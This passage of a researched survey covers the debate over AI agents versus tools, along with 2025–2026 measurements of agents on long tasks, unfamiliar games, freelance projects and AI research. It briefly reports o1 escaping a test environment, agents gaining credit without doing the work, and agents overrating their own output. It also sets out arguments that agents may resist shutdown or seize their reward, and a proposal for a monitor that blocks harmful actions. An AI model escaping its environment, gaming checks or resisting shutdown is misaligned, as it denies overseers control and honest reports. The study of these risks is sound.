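Gwern's other reason was that agents would be more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system that chooses its own actions can learn more from less data. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another photograph of a dog, so it does better if it can request cats. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and reaching positions that no person had recorded. Gwern added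 a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting, and then it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when to refrain, and Gwern acknowledged that it allows the two to be equally intelligent.

But Gwern counted many things as actions, including choosing which examples to train on, how long to compute, and which parts of an input to focus on, a technique known as attention. GPT-3 and its successors rely on attention, so by this standard a chatbot that only answers questions already takes actions. These examples are a much stronger argument for building systems that direct their own learning and computation than for building systems that book flights or run companies.

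### General ability from many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, thought the dispute began with a mistaken idea of general AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded job. He called this comprehensive AI services.

The collection becomes general because some of its services develop new ones, so no single program has to pursue anything wider than its own task. Suppose a hospital wants a program that spots broken wrists on X-rays. One service works out what the hospital needs, another proposes designs, others train and test the program, and another monitors it in use. The finished program only reads X-rays, but if the hospital later wants to forecast admissions, the same services can build a forecaster.

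Drexler used translation to show that broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals. A translation system benefits from knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, but its job is to turn one text into another, and training it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on the text. Even if the argument from experience is right, he added, the system that learns doesn't have to be the one that acts. Developers can pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, use it to train a better driving program, and send that program back to the cars, which need not learn anything themselves.

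Drexler's proposal also answers part of the argument from work. AI research is made up of tasks, so researchers could automate them one at a time until AI was speeding up its own development, without any agent that rewrote itself. One of his section titles is "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

Drexler expected some of the services to be agents with limited tasks, but he thought a single agent with open-ended goals was unnecessary. He probably underestimated the demand for such an agent. Someone who wants a small business to make more money doesn't know which services to ask for. Finding that out is most of the work, and an agent that could do it would be worth a lot.

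### When chatbots became agents

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. ChatGPT was a tool when OpenAI released it in November 2022, since people asked it questions and did the rest themselves. Within five months people were running the agent Auto-GPT, and by the end of 2024 companies were marketing agents as the next big advance. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that companies make agents because their users want them.

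The delay also fits Gwern's expectation that people would prefer agents unless they were considerably worse than tools, as agents were in 2023. The essay listed law and the fear of rare disasters among the things that might delay agents, and early in 2025 companies were still holding back agents that could make purchases on their own.

The prediction about intelligence was less accurate at first, because the most general systems of 2020 to 2023 had learned from a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of it. Gwern has since added to the essay that GPT-3 imitated agents surprisingly well after learning only to predict text. Learning by trial and error became important again in 2024 with o1.

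*Aren't AIs just tools?* goes further, arguing that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not the engineers want that. It cites a test in which o1 got out of its test environment to fix what was broken. This is some evidence that training for hard problems can produce initiative nobody asked for, though a few cases can't show how strong the tendency is.

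Drexler was partly right too. Developers train a model centrally and then release it, as he described, and most conversations with a chatbot are bounded tasks. But he expected breadth to come from combining many narrower systems, whereas a single model can translate, program and answer legal questions.

Companies turned their models into agents because agents can do more for a customer. That would be true even if a chatbot could match people at every intellectual task, so this shift doesn't show that a general AI has to be an agent.

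### Rating capability and autonomy separately

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed separating general intelligence from agency. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT an "emerging" AGI, one level below competent, because it wrote short essays and simple programs competently but was weaker at most other tasks.

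They rate autonomy on a separate scale, according to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary. The AI can be a tool that automates small parts of a task, a consultant that does substantial work when a person calls on it, a collaborator, an expert that leads while people give guidance, or a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people choose which level to use.

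The chess program Stockfish shows how far ratings for performance and autonomy can differ. Morris and colleagues put it at the top of their performance scale, as a superhuman but narrow system. When a player uses it to check a finished game, it is only a consultant. If she connects it to a website and lets it play opponents unattended, it becomes more autonomous without getting better at chess.

Morris and colleagues don't require AGI to act without supervision. It must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but they hold that showing it can do the tasks is enough, even if nobody deploys it. Shane Legg co-wrote the paper, although the measure of intelligence he had published with Hutter in 2007 applied only to agents.

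Later frameworks treat autonomy even more plainly as a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows how developers could give the user any of five roles without changing an agent's model, tools or environment. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), written for use inside a large company, rates an agent's capabilities and uses the rating to set the most autonomy the company may allow it, though the company can choose to allow less.

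In practice, it is hard to measure autonomy and capability separately. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. Measuring capability can also require autonomy, because if a person corrects every step of a week-long task, nobody finds out whether the system could have recovered from its own mistakes.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, wants to build a powerful AI that is not an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain the available data with a system that answers questions by working out how probable each answer is, given those theories.

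Suppose the fish in a river are dying. The world model might give a 60 percent probability to a chemical leak from a factory, 30 percent to warm water and 10 percent to disease. Someone asks whether the fish will recover if the factory stops discharging. If the chance of recovery is 90 percent under the first theory and 20 percent under each of the others, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 62 percent. The system could also calculate which measurement would best distinguish the theories. Gwern thought a system needed agency to choose its data well, but here people can take the measurement.

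Bengio and colleagues prefer this design because nobody knows how to give an agent a goal that rules out everything people would object to. An agent is usually more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and gains more resources, so it may resist being switched off. An agent trained by reward may also find that it can get more reward by seizing control of the reward than by doing the task. Training a model to imitate people causes other problems, since people deceive each other and want to survive. A Scientist AI would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it, so it would treat a lie as evidence about the person who told it.

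Even a system that only makes forecasts can affect the world. If it predicts that a candidate will lose an election, her supporters may stay at home. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that it answer as if it did not exist or had no influence on events. They also propose a training method with a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so that more computing power would bring the system closer to them. But this guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, so a real system would always be an approximation.

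They foresee three uses: helping scientists, helping to build more advanced AI safely, and checking what agents do. To check an agent, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

The paper sets out a research plan, and in June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the system. The plan gives a reason to think that a system could understand a great deal without pursuing goals, but only a working Scientist AI could show whether it would match agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency. They also warn that someone could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal, acting on the answer and reporting the result. ReAct's software ran much the same loop.

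### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would allow agents but not fully autonomous ones. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths that programmers have written, chooses which tools to use, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

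They considered values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and found that most of the risks grow with autonomy. An agent that can use a bank account to buy things, for example, can also empty the account. Some benefits, including efficiency, grow as well, but they found no clear benefit that only full autonomy could provide. As a comparison, they cited a night in 1980 when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their posts, and the alarm was found to be false only because people checked it against other systems.

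The comparison is a good argument for keeping people in charge of decisions that nobody can undo. The scale is less convincing, because it ranks systems by who writes the code rather than by what the code can affect. Voyager ranks at the top because it wrote and ran its own programs, but the worst it could do was waste materials in Minecraft. A program that chose when to fire a missile through a ready-made command would rank lower. Later accidents with agents on real systems support the worry about giving up control, but they don't show that the limit should be set at systems that write and run their own code.

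Mitchell and colleagues also considered the view that AGI would by nature be fully autonomous, in which case their position would be an argument against building it. They replied that if anyone develops AGI, people should keep some control over it. This reply assumes that a system can have general ability without being fully autonomous, as Morris and colleagues had proposed.

### Agents and world models

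In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it chooses can recover the model without looking inside the agent.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a robot is at a sticking door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. It will push ten times, but first it has to turn left or right. If it turns left, it succeeds when the door opens six times or fewer, and if it turns right, it succeeds when the door opens seven times or more. Turning right works about 65 percent of the time, so a competent robot turns right. If the dividing line moves up by one, turning right succeeds only when the door opens at least eight times, which has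 a probability of about 38 percent, so the robot turns left. Someone who sees the choice change can infer that the door opens on roughly seven pushes in ten, without knowing how the robot works inside.

The theorem puts a limit on the error in each probability recovered in this way:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability, and n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. δ measures how far the agent falls short of a perfect one, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. If an outcome has a probability of 0.7, a perfect agent's choices reveal that probability to within about 0.2 when the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and to within about 0.06 at 101 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often, the maximum error at 101 steps rises to about 0.09. Agents that handle long tasks therefore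 need good models even if they fail often. They can still be badly wrong about rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times the true probability.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see all of it and get from any state to any other. An AI agent that books travel online meets none of these conditions exactly. Fares change, airlines hide next week's prices, and nobody can catch a flight that has already left. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to get its next step right doesn't need a model of its environment. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

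The theorem bears on Rodney Brooks's view that robots could do without a central model of the world. Herbert had one purpose, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A version that could pursue many long goals would have to contain a model in some form, even if no engineer had built one in. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be seen as implicitly containing a model. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

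The theorem shows that a general agent must contain a world model, but a system with a world model need not be an agent. Scientist AI is meant to have a world model without being an agent. The theorem also doesn't show that a system has to act for itself to learn a world model. The agents in the experiment learned from records of random moves, not from moves they had chosen.

Richens and colleagues point out that a good enough model can be used to find effective actions for any well-defined goal without further practice. A passive system that understood the world that well would need little more than a planner and a loop to become an agent, so whether it stayed passive would depend mostly on the people who ran it.

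## How agents did on tests of long and unfamiliar tasks, 2025 to 2026

The agents of 2023 accepted almost any goal, but they lost track of long tasks and relied heavily on what people had already written about their surroundings. Researchers have since tested both weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can manage. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, tests how agents cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

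### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

Most tests give a percentage, which is hard to interpret unless you know how difficult the questions were. METR instead expresses an agent's ability as an amount of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. One of the longer tasks is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip.
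2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, because √(2 × 8) = 4. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.
3. It puts a model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got credit without really doing the work.
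4. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This is the model's time horizon.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and its curve crossed 80 percent at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. Those two points make b about 0.8, which gives the rest of the curve:

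| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often take it to be how long the agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The 50 percent chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

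The people METR hires also start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours late that year, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in 2026. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is closer to three and a half working days than to the working week that some described, including Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

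The two end points give a slightly slower rate, 4.2 months per doubling. The horizon grew from one hour to 27 in twenty months, which is about 4.75 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would have reached about 47 hours.

The figures can differ partly because METR fits a trend to many models, while the simple calculation uses only two. METR also plots each model at its release date, not at the date of the report. If the two models came out 18 months apart instead of 20, the same calculation gives 3.8 months.

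The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). The trend since 2019 had a doubling time of 196 days. So it is safer to say that the horizon has recently doubled about every three to four months than to rely on any one figure.

The horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had few tasks that long, it had often estimated the human times, and the best models were already solving most of the set. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set contains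 much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are also estimates. Timing people on tasks that take several days is slow and very expensive.

Two independent checks suggest that the growth is real even if the exact lengths are doubtful. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

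The other check is whether a tenfold increase in time horizon represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. This makes some of the growth before 2025 less impressive, but not the growth from one hour to 27, which took place above the 2-to-30-minute range.

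In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast much too conservative. The January forecast now looks quite good against the 27 hours measured in November, though the comparison is loose because that measurement came from different tasks.

### What the time horizon leaves out

Succeeding half the time is often not good enough. A company that gives an agent day-long tasks and can use half the results still has to check all of them. GPT-5's horizon at 80 percent success was less than a fifth of its horizon at 50 percent. Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about half a minute, but that goes well beyond what the data can support. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 percent because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects horizons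 at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50 percent horizon, as the 80 percent horizon has.

METR's original tasks also had clear instructions and answers that a program could check. Most jobs require people to deal with colleagues, find out what is really wanted and produce work that only another person can judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, which a program can pass even if it is too badly organised to use.

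The November report therefore included work that calls for judgment. In one task, models were asked to design AI tests for METR's own research. Staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier the best had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for them.

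One likely reason for the difference is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check thousands of attempts quickly, as it can in mathematics and coding. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in the same two fields. This fits a limited version of the argument from experience. Practice has greatly improved agents where feedback is fast and reliable, but there is much less evidence that it improves their judgment about which research to do.

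*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work their own staff give to AI. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, calculates that estimates based on METR's chart, at 80 percent success, are 33 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. Faisal gives Naam's horizons for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the chart-based estimates would be roughly nine hours and six hours.

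These ratios are rough, partly because Naam inferred the longer figures from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's tests of the same models. Staff may also give an AI tasks that nobody could complete, while most of METR's tasks have a known solution. But even if the true gap is only a quarter as large, a horizon of several hours on METR's tasks would be a poor guide to how much of an employee's day an agent can take over.

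### Games without instructions

Unlike METR's tests, ARC-AGI-3 gives agents no instructions. It comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that develops François Chollet's ARC puzzles, and uses turn-based games instead of coloured grids. Each game has several levels, and the player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the aim by trying things. One game has coloured mechanisms that the player can extend, retract and rotate. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

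ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the four abilities that the games are meant to test. An agent has to explore, since nobody gives it the information it needs, and build a model that predicts what its actions will do. It also has to work out which state of the game to aim for, and plan a way there, correcting the plan when something unexpected happens.

The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how few actions it uses. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it used the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the baseline. If the baseline is 40, an agent that takes 400 actions scores worse than one that takes 40. This follows Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns, although the score counts only actions in the game, not the experience a model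 gained in training.

In the spring of 2026, leading models could do almost nothing in these games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-5.6 scored about 8 percent in July, compared with 92.5 percent on the older grid puzzles. This gap looked like good evidence that a system can reason well about a puzzle it is given and still be poor at finding things out by acting.

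OpenAI then found that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was partly due to the official test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. The score tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and let the model summarise the history as it grew long, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

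### One model, two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other used OpenAI's own features to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. ARC Prize repeated both tests at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

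| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helped a great deal when the model had only its notes, but made almost no difference when the harness preserved its earlier work. The best run with preserved reasoning also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, apparently because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

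The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right that the software deserved the credit. Neither harness gave the model any information about the games, so it had to discover the rules itself. But it could use everything it discovered only if the harness preserved it, and without that help it might fail to solve a game.

Choosing which score to compare with a person's is harder. The people in ARC Prize's study had no notepad but remembered their earlier moves, so the harness that preserves reasoning is arguably closer to their situation. But deciding what is worth writing down is also part of intelligence, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone.

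These results support the argument from missing parts better than anything from 2023. When researchers added memory to an unchanged model, it went from solving much of an unfamiliar test to nearly all of it. The model still has to be good enough to use the memory, since GPT-5.6 Sol remained far from a full score even when its reasoning was kept. The harness also only had to preserve what happened during a game. ARC-AGI-3 does not test the lasting memory, built up over months, that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had doubted add-ons could replace.

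In its notes, Astra recorded the rules of a game as short symbolic statements, along with the positions of objects and lists of planned moves. ARC Prize also tried it in a third harness that let it write and run programs. For the maze with guards, it wrote programs for finding routes, for combat, for the movement of the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what it saw.

This is much like the machine Minsky proposed in 1955. Astra worked out what each action did, whereas Shakey's programmers had to describe its actions for it.

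Astra also needed less practice than people. At maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their efficiency advantage for longer. It found that once leading models understand how a game works, they usually finish in about as many actions as a person. But Chollet's definition also takes prior knowledge into account, and a model trained on a large share of everything people have written starts with a great deal of it.

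Several other models reached similar scores within about two months. On ARC Prize's list, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 99.1 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.7 percent. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness, but it lists GPT-6 at its higher score, so the newer scores are probably comparable to that one. The best models are now good at both static puzzles and exploring, but skill at the first still doesn't guarantee skill at the second. Most other models are still far behind on this test, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gets only about 6 percent despite scoring 78 percent on the older puzzles.

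When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small, always respond to an action in the same way, and have a definite end. Someone starting a new job also has to work out the rules by trying things, but the rules change, colleagues react differently from one day to the next, and the work may have no definite end. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability for one family of games.

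### Small errors over many steps

A chatbot's user may tolerate an error rate of 3 percent, but errors accumulate over the many steps of an agent's task. If the agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting them all right is pⁿ:

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | practically 0% |
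| 99% | 90% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage, so if the rate of uncorrected mistakes keeps halving, the time horizon can grow exponentially without any sudden gain in intelligence.

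Real agents fit this simple model only approximately. GPT-5's horizon at 80 percent success was less than a fifth of its horizon at 50 percent, whereas it would have been about a third if every failure were a random mistake. The gap would make sense if some tasks, even short ones, require something the model can't do, which would also explain why it failed some of them on every attempt.

Agents can also correct themselves. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 3 percent of steps but detects and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.3 percent of steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 5 percent to 74 percent. Correcting mistakes is much easier in programming, where a failed test points to the mistake, than in work without such checks. An agent that misreads the date on a scanned invoice will probably enter it, get no error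 message and continue with the next invoice.

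## What agents did in paid work, research and real systems, 2025 to 2026

According to the argument from work, AI is general when it can do most human work, including AI research, and that work requires acting. Most work involves changing something, such as a set of accounts or a building, and checking whether the change came out right. A system that only answers questions leaves those tasks to somebody else. The argument needs evidence from real jobs because an agent that copies the wrong date from an invoice and carries on may still score well on a test, but an employer has to find and correct the mistake.

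### Freelance projects

The broadest test of paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. For one project, the client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of a flat, and wants three designs for the bathroom and six ways to arrange the furniture. Other projects include animating a new pair of earbuds and making a browser game.

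The judging works like this:

1. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and has to deliver finished work without asking questions.
2. A trained evaluator compares the result with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's work has small flaws, the agent's may have similar ones.
3. Two more evaluators do the same, and the majority decides.
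4. The agent's score is the percentage of projects in which its work was at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. The evaluators agreed 94 percent of the time and needed only about 11 minutes per project, largely because the early agents made obvious mistakes. Judging will probably get slower and less consistent as the agents' work improves.

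In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, a score of 2.5 percent. Across all the agents, nearly half of the deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete and 18 percent included corrupt files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house could look different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly work such as logos, sound effects and interactive charts that needed only code.

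The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with the company Scale AI, reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by the middle of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

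Some of the early rise came from better harnesses. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs for drawing, video editing and other work. Because agents tended to overrate their own work, it also added a second agent that compared the files with the brief and sent the work back for changes. These additions improved the results, which gives some support to the argument from missing parts, but the center did not measure how much each one contributed.

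An AI critic can help an agent improve its work, but it is a poor substitute for a human judge. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores matched people's scores for older AI models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.3 percent. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the room, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, which is the kind of work agents did badly.

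The index sets a high standard for generality, because hardly any individual could do 99 of these projects as well as a professional. An architect who can redesign a bathroom usually can't also compose music and program a game. Fable 5.2 therefore covers a wider range of work than a typical person, but falls well short of the specialists a client could hire.

### The jobs left out

The projects come from 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues excluded several kinds of work because they were hard to test in a standard way:

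- physical work, such as photographing a local event
- work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service
- work that requires a team, such as project management
- work whose results take time to appear, such as moving a website up in search results
- open-ended jobs with no finished product
- most legal work, because the files contain personal information

They also left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them. That exclusion lowers the agents' scores, while leaving out clients and colleagues probably raises them. A real client with a bathroom to redesign may reject all three designs, mention that her father uses a wheelchair, and ask for something cheaper. The index instead gives the agent a brief containing everything it needs to know. McCarthy would have called this a bounded situation, in which a person has chosen the relevant facts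 in advance.

The index is also poor evidence of how an agent would do as an employee, because agents in this test start each project afresh. A new bookkeeper, by contrast, learns over several months which suppliers always send invoices late.

Mazeika and colleagues think that a system able to do all current remote work, without special training for the test, could probably learn new jobs too. They contrast it with the pocket calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the jobs they moved to next. Their inference is reasonable for a score near 100 percent. A score of 41 percent shows broad skill at existing kinds of work, but is weaker evidence of whether the system could learn a new kind.

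The results also limit what employers can infer from time horizons. On these projects, agents did not succeed less often when the work would take a professional longer. They finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

### Agents in AI laboratories

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents that do AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

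A second report, in November, counted tasks that agents had finished with no help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are estimates, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period. Researchers may have got better at choosing which tasks to give agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. The rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

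Agents play little part in deciding what to research. In August 2026, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text they produced at OpenAI. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgment and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. However, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce important insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

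Even very good agents may speed up research less than these figures suggest. Suppose an experiment takes ten days: three to write the code, two to monitor the run for faults, three to wait for computers and two to decide what the results mean. If agents did the coding and monitoring instantly, the experiment would still take five days. Research would go twice as fast, but further improvement in coding would not speed it up any more. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main limit.

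METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, spent 11 weeks investigating whether Anthropic's research had sped up. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relies heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI. If that is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

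In October 2026, Google DeepMind found that its progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had done better than the trend predicted, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, told an interviewer that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

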